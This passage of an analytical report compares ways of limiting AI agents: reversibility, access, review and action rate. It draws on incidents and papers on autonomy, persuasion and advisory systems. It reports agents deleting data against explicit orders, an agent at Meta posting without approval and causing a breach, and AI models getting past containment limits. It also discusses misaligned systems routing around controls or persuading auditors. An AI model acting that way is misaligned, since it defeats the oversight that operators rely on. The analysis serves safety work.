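The entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute. At Knight, senior staff noticed the problem almost immediately, so more frequent checks wouldn't have helped, and the firm couldn't take back trades without the other side's agreement. A $2 million limit that actually blocked orders would have stopped the losses almost at once. At PocketOS, one call did the damage, so the rate didn't matter. An approver might have refused that call, but Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. In the case of the 48,218 files, the cleanup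 probably looked routine, but an agent that could write only to the copies could not have deleted the originals.

The AI Village row is the exception, because that case lacked a lasting correction and none of the four changes provides one.

Narrower access does best in six of the table's seven rows, but hindsight makes it look more effective than it is. After an accident, anyone can easily identify permissions that the task didn't need, such as those on PocketOS's token. The table also understates the benefit of reversibility, because an error that someone quickly undoes rarely becomes a named incident.

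### The case for reversibility

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility "the single most important criterion, because reversibility converts an error into a cost". The paper is about AI systems that write, defend and attack software. Five properties of an action determine how much autonomy a system may have in taking it:

- how bad an error would be
- whether and how quickly somebody can undo it
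- whether there is time for a competent person to review it
- whether an independent check exists, preferably one that doesn't rely on a similar model
- whether an attacker can influence the inputs

Sometimes reversibility alone determines whether a person must approve an action. A security system may disconnect a live server from the network without approval if automatic restoration is in place and someone has tested it. Otherwise, a person has to approve the same action on the same server.

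Ghanem cites the Replit deletion as real-world evidence. The agent deleted data despite an explicit order to change nothing, and a saved copy made it possible to recover the data. Ghanem concludes that reversibility mattered and the instruction did not. That is fair, but Replit's remedies also included separating live data from development data, a limit on access that would have prevented the damage.

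The seven incidents fit the claim about errors and harm quite well. A thirty-day undo would have prevented none of them, but it would have reduced the harm in three and did reduce it in a fourth. The difficulty is how much harm remains. In the study of 290 reports, nearly half of the recoverable cases took substantial effort to repair. Leaks of secrets, which restoring a file can't repair, made up 17% of the harmful cases and attacks.

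Reversibility also carries less weight in Ghanem's rules than in the slogan. An action qualifies for full autonomy only if it is easily reversible, low in consequence, independently checkable and out of attackers' reach. Another rule allows an action without individual approval, even if no one can undo it, when a good independent check exists and there is no time for review. That conflicts with Ghanem's description of this autonomy level as covering only reversible actions. Ghanem states that the paper reports no new experiment, so the ranking is an argument about design that still needs testing.

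### The case for autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people hand over, the more risks arise. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second the model chooses between paths, at the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. At the fifth, which they say nobody should build, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the 2026 paper about overseers losing their skills.

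They reached this view by collecting statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorting the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They conclude that risk rises with autonomy for nine of the values, while more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for the other five, including efficiency and equity. They find no clear benefit unique to full autonomy.

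In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and discovered the false alarm. This is a strong argument for human review, but its strength depends on the stakes, because a similar error in a computer that controlled heating would matter far less.

AI agents can have high autonomy even when little is at stake. In Anthropic's clusters, agents that check whether systems are running score 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another example, in which Anthropic let Claude choose the stock and set the prices for an office vending machine. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Claude had a lot of freedom, but the possible losses were limited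 because it was only running a vending machine.

Neither example refutes Mitchell and colleagues. Customers presumably grant the most autonomy where mistakes do little harm, which would keep risk scores low among autonomous agents even if autonomy were dangerous. In addition, Anthropic's risk score measures how bad an error would be, whereas autonomy may mainly affect how many errors occur and how long they go unnoticed. The 80 reports in which users had switched approvals off are consistent with that effect.

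The larger problem is that their top level combines two variables, access and lack of human review. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code available to the agent and can block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around the block and so expand its own access. That ability would remain dangerous even if a person clicked "approve" before each program ran. Conversely, an agent with a fixed set of tools could run for a month without review and still rank below the top level. Much of the argument against full autonomy is therefore about unlimited access.

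### The case for ranking nothing

Singapore's official guidance lists factors and leaves the weighing to companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and its current version dates from May, with an update in June. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January. The framework treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood:

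| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| how much error the field tolerates | the agent's autonomy |
| access to sensitive data | the complexity of the task |
| access to external systems | access to external systems |
| the scope of its actions, such as reading or writing | reliance on an outside supplier |
| reversibility | the complexity of the whole system |

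Separating the severity of errors from their likelihood removes part of the dispute. Reversibility limits how bad an error is, autonomy affects how often errors happen, and a company can't decide which matters more until it knows both its error rate and its stakes. External access is the only factor listed under both severity and likelihood, because an agent can damage an outside system and can also receive malicious instructions from it. IMDA discusses action rate separately, as something that makes other risks worse because oversight can't keep up.

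An unranked list is hard to prove wrong because it predicts so little. It works as a checklist, but a company with money for only one improvement has to rank the items itself. A case study in the framework shows how the automation company Dayos did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

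| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets, access requests | act once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | failed connections between systems | diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | security changes, updates to live systems | nothing |

Dayos treats every action in the first row as fully reversible, with no lasting damage from errors. That seems doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, the employee may read it before the next audit, and revoking access won't undo that. The user's confirmation is no safeguard either, because the person who asked for access has little reason to object to getting it. The case study reports that the company saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rates, so outsiders can't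 tell how well the tiers work.

### Why counting incidents can't settle it

It is tempting to take the 290 reports, count the variables involved and declare a winner. But users had switched approvals off in 28% of the reports, and that figure means nothing without knowing how often people work that way when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code put fully automatic approval at about 20% of sessions for new users and over 40% for experienced ones. The apparent danger depends on which figure is closer to the truth for all users:

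| Share of all use with approvals off | Reports per unit of use, compared with use with approvals on |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times as many |
| 28% | the same |
| 40% | 0.6 times as many |

The same 80 reports could therefore make switching off approvals look harmful, harmless or protective. Counts by product have the same problem. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Google's Gemini in 32, but this may only mean that more people used Claude Code or that its users file more complaints.

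Reports also overrepresent harm, because people write them after noticing that something has gone wrong. A collection of them will contain few errors that a reviewer stopped or somebody reversed within a minute, and almost none that are still undiscovered. Anyone relying on such a collection will underestimate the value of controls that prevent errors or quickly reverse them, and will probably underestimate the risk of leaks, since a copied password is much harder to notice than a deleted folder.

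Even with perfect reporting, the variables would be hard to separate because they tend to change together. Someone who turns off approvals probably also gives the agent longer jobs and broader permissions, so a bad result could come from any of the three. One limit can even lead to the removal of another. A user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its protection against deletions because it got in the way of cleaning up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Someone counting incidents could reasonably list this one under access, review or reversibility.

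### A comparison that could settle it

The obvious remedy is an experiment that runs the same tasks many times and changes one variable at a time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy while its capabilities and environment stay fixed, which is what such an experiment needs. The storage job would suit it well:

1. Build a test copy of the company's 12,000 volumes and plant some valuable archives that look unused.
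2. Run the deployment with the nightly report many times, with the same model and instructions, and record the loss in money, including the cost of repairs.
3. Repeat this with a lower action rate, then with more frequent reviews, then with a longer recovery window and then with narrower credentials, resetting everything else each time.
4. Compare the average loss and also the worst runs, since an average can conceal a rare disaster.

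The changes have to be comparable. If the action rate and the number of accessible systems are each halved, one change may cause a day's delay while the other takes a month of engineering. It would be fairer to give each change the same budget and see which reduces risk the most.

Testing the effect of action rate takes two experiments. If a person reviews the work every night, slowing the system also reduces the number of steps it takes between reviews. A second experiment, with a review after every 1,000 deletions, would separate the two effects. Cihon et al., in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose scoring the code that controls an agent, without running the agent, separately for its possible impact and for the oversight it allows. Experimenters could use these scores to check that they had changed only what they intended.

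The number of runs needed is a serious obstacle. If 5% of ordinary runs end in serious harm and a change halves that share, an experiment needs about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one run in a thousand ends in serious harm, detecting the same halving takes about 47,000 runs of each version. Experimenters would therefore have to plant archives instead of waiting for natural accidents. They would also need real reviewers with something to lose, because a simulated reviewer catches whatever share of errors its programmer chooses. Because reviews and recovery windows work much better together than separately, a full experiment would also test combinations of the four variables, which means 16 versions if each variable has two settings.

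A file system developed in the same research as the collection of 290 reports holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did and lets the agent undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less of the user's attention. These results suggest that reversibility helps, but they can't be attributed to undo alone, because the system also gave agents better information and prompted users about access to sensitive files.

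Ghanem proposes an experiment comparing approval of every action with an audit of a sample, in a system confined to reversible actions with limited consequences. Ghanem predicts that the audit will catch a larger share of errors when volume is high, and says the prediction fails if approvers keep catching the same share of errors as volume rises.

Companies could also learn from changes they make anyway. When Railway extended its 48-hour undo to its API, it changed reversibility for all its customers at once, while their agents and working habits presumably stayed about the same that week. Railway could compare how many accidental deletions became permanent losses before and after the change. It would need to include deletions that customers reversed without complaining.

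## Harm from systems that only advise, and other limits of the four variables

In the storage company's first deployment, the system only lists volumes that look unused, and an employee deletes them. The system takes no actions, so *r* is zero and the loss formula gives an expected loss of zero. But if the list includes the accounts archive and the employee deletes everything on it, the company still loses the archive.

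The argument that such a system (a tool, in Karnofsky's terms) is safer than an agent has four premises:

1. An AI system's output does harm only if it leads to an action.
2. If the system only advises, a person performs that action.
3. The person would notice a bad plan.
4. If not, people act slowly enough for somebody to stop them.

The first premise is true except when advice does harm by preventing an action, as when a chatbot wrongly tells someone that chest pain can wait until Monday. The second is true by definition if the system only advises. The other two are claims about how people behave, and there is evidence against both.

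### A breach at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which broke the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, reported that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees could see sensitive company and user data that they had no authorisation to see. (ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it was over two hours.)

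Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the post carried a label showing that an AI had written it.

The agent overstepped when it posted, but the post itself exposed nothing. If the agent had asked first, the engineer who requested the analysis might well have approved the post, and the colleague would then have read the same advice.

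This deployment would have looked almost harmless by the four variables. The agent's only relevant action was posting on a forum, and anyone with the right permissions could have deleted the post. The change that exposed the data relied on the colleague's permissions. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" and only needed a person to trust its output. Breadth of access is supposed to include the people a system can affect, but a company that measures access by credentials is unlikely to include everyone who reads a forum.

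The incident doesn't show that an AI's advice is worse than a colleague's. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that, according to an employee, other security problems made the incident worse. A company where one employee's mistake can expose user data is also at risk from bad advice from people. But the third premise failed here in fairly favourable conditions, with a technical reader and a clear label. People mostly ask for advice about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the answer.

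### Can people recognise bad advice?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far AI systems can change people's minds with text alone. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant did the following:

1. They rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100.
2. They discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human persuader. Nobody told them which it was.
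3. They rated their agreement again.

A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

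| Comparison | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI against ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| AI against professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI against the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| AI against elite debaters | 4.6 |
| AI against elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI slowed to human speed and length, against coached debaters | 0.0 |

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at a human debater's speed. Normally it replied within a second, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. None of the four variables measures this speed, because a chatbot that only answers its user takes no actions, however fast it writes.

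Participants were poor at recognising false claims. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The fourth experiment measured donations. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI, which had no access to anyone's money, increased it by 21.3 pence.

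The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for advice give it no such instruction. The participants were also paid volunteers who were talking to strangers and could lose at most £1. The experiments therefore show what AI systems can do with text, but not how often ordinary advice misleads people.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about advice, because persuasion has to last only a few minutes for someone to change a security setting or send money.

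The third premise is therefore unreliable, especially when readers cannot independently check an answer. The premise is much safer to rely on where checking is easy, as with code that comes with good tests, though somebody still has to run the tests. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

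### One adviser, many followers

The fourth premise fails when a single step can do serious harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses this case and Knight Capital's to show that one accepted change can cause severe harm if it goes through a privileged channel. An engineer who follows a chatbot's instructions may have the same kind of privileges, though neither case involved AI advice.

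People acting slowly can also do a lot of damage together. A driver can stop following Google Maps at any time, but when thousands of drivers follow the same directions, they change the traffic. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse.

A chatbot that only gives advice has an action rate of zero, but a systematic fault in its answers can still lead many people to make the same mistake. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer to 100,000 people a day, and 1% of them follow it without checking. That makes 1,000 wrong steps a day, or about 42 an hour, by people acting independently. The chatbot's provider can correct the answer for the next person who asks, but nobody can stop the people already acting on it.

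### Should unchecked advice count as an unreviewed action?

Suppose the storage company's employee scrolls through the list of 12,000 volumes in an hour, at 0.3 seconds each, and then pastes the whole list into a delete command. Nominally, this deployment has no steps between reviews, but the 12,000 deletions get almost no review, and there are more of them than in a full day of the deployment that reports every night.

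These deletions should arguably count as the system's actions, because the mistake and the damage are the same whether the system or an employee enters the command. Counting only tool calls would also let a company improve its figures without making anyone safer, by having employees paste in the commands by hand.

On the other hand, tool calls appear in logs, but nobody records which of an employee's decisions came from a chatbot. The employee may also check only part of the output, recognising some volumes and pasting in the rest unchecked. If the company attributes every unchecked step to the AI system, it may overlook that the employee had the authority to refuse the output and a duty to check it.

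It seems best to keep the narrow definition of an action but to estimate the loss from advice as well:

loss from advice = pieces of advice × share that is wrong × share of wrong advice that people follow × loss per wrong step

The last factor depends on the permissions of the person who follows the advice, and the third depends on how carefully people check the advice. If 12 of the 12,000 volumes are listed by mistake and the employee catches 13.6% of these errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the company loses about ten volumes it needed. It would lose the same number if the system asked before each deletion and the approver had the same catch rate. A list is safer only if people check it better than they check approval prompts. They might, because a list lets them compare volumes and notice patterns.

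### The pressure to remove the person

An advisory system may not stay advisory. Gwern's economic argument runs as follows:

1. The slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed.
2. As AI systems improve, the person accounts for more and more of the delay, so the gain from removing them grows. It may even justify using a worse system that is faster or cheaper.
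3. Eventually the person may introduce more errors than they correct. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, games increasingly turned on human mistakes, including misclicks.
4. Customers want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver wants to arrive, with or without good directions.

The first two steps fit the storage job well. The approvals alone take 200 hours, so a faster model wouldn't shorten the job. A hundred copies working without an approver would finish it in twenty minutes.

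*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that agents will also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to try and learn from the result. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. In principle, an agent can always match a tool because it can decline to act whenever acting doesn't help, but this assumes it has enough data to learn when to decline.

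If Gwern is right, somebody will soon want to change the limits chosen at launch. People use automatic approval more as they gain experience with Claude Code, which fits this prediction. A company should therefore reassess a deployment whenever anyone adds a tool, expands a credential's access or removes an approval prompt.

The pressure is stronger on some limits than on others. Approval prompts and rate caps slow people down every day, but few people will complain that an AI system can't delete off-site backups.

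### Restricted systems that people did build

Eric Drexler made the opposite forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern cites as arguing that tools for narrow domains will win economically despite the advantages of agents. ChatGPT could only answer users when OpenAI launched it in 2022, but it became enormously popular, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. The record so far is mixed, because these systems were far more general than Drexler's narrow tools but acted far less than Gwern's agents.

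Companies have since connected many of the same models to tools, as Gwern predicted, but the resulting products often keep some restrictions. OpenAI's example of a coding agent can propose a change but not merge it, and Dayos bars its agent from doing anything about security changes. Both are useful because most of the work comes before the risky step, so leaving that step to a person adds little time.

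Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. That seems right for routine work, where a person mostly adds delay. Where a mistake would be very expensive, the company that profits from removing the person may also have to pay for the damage, which can give it a reason to keep the person.

### When errors are not accidents

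The loss formula treats errors as independent accidents with a fixed probability, *p*. It assumes that if the company blocks one route to harm, harmful actions on the other routes stay as rare as before.

A system pursuing a goal that its owners don't want would take the limits on it into account when choosing its actions. If a limit blocked one method, the system would look for another, so the chance of each kind of harm would depend on the limits. Other inputs would change too, including the share of actions that are irreversible. Anthropic estimated this share at 0.8% for ordinary tool calls, but a system with a use for permanent changes would make them far more often. A capable planner whose training had left it with the wrong goal would behave this way even if it were neither conscious nor hostile.

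This objection also applies to advisers. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner controls. The most useful of those resources may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could instead have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, making it an agent indirectly.

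A commenter replied that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when somebody asks the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to produce one plan and stop will stop. The response was that stopping after the plan does nothing to make the plan safe. Armstrong's discussion leaves open how far the argument applies beyond a toy example to real systems.

Terrorism researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years. American agencies prioritize infrastructure protection using methods based on multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) identifies weaknesses that can make such methods a poor guide to spending. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) examines how to divide a limited budget among several sites. It finds that the best policy is to concentrate the money where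 it has the most effect if the danger comes from chance, but to spread it so as to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the danger comes from an adversary.

Suppose an AI system at the storage company can reach two databases, each worth $100,000. It works on the first every day and has a 9% chance each year of accidentally destroying it. It almost never uses the second and has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying that one. The company can afford either a complete backup of one database or partial backups of both, which would limit the loss on either to $40,000.

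| Protection | Expected yearly loss from accidents | Loss if the system destroys whichever database would cost the most |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,100 | $100,000 |
| Complete backup of the first database | $100 | $100,000 |
| Partial backups of both | $3,640 | $40,000 |

A company that worries only about accidents should choose the complete backup, but that backup doesn't help a company that expects the system to pick its target, because the second database is still exposed. For the second company, the worst case is a better guide than the average, as in Christiano's definition of low stakes.

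The usual reply, and a strong one, is that narrow access and the ability to undo actions limit the damage whatever the system's goals. The rates at which review catches harmful commands offer less assurance, because the tests used commands that nobody had chosen to look harmless.

However, limits on a system contain the damage only if they hold. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had joined other AI developers in admitting that models under test had got past the limits meant to contain them. A system can also cause harm beyond its own access, without breaking any technical barrier, if someone with wider permissions follows its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could even persuade the people who audit them.

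### What still separates advice from action

An advisory system's mistakes have no effect when nobody is paying attention. If the storage company's employee goes home ill, the list stays on the screen and the system deletes no volumes. Under the deployment with nightly reports, the system deletes another 8,640 volumes in the next 24 hours. This difference doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad plan. It also holds for a system with an unwanted goal, provided the system really can't act.

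Advice loses most of its safety advantage when an inattentive person carries it out. If an employee pastes in the whole list, the system is in effect acting with the employee's permissions. Advice is still safer if the person knows something the system doesn't, such as which department opens its archive once a year, and takes the time to use that knowledge. The company could encourage this by giving the employee credentials that allow only fifty volumes to be deleted at a time. Deleting everything on the list would then take 240 separate decisions, and an employee who became suspicious at the third could still save nearly all the volumes.
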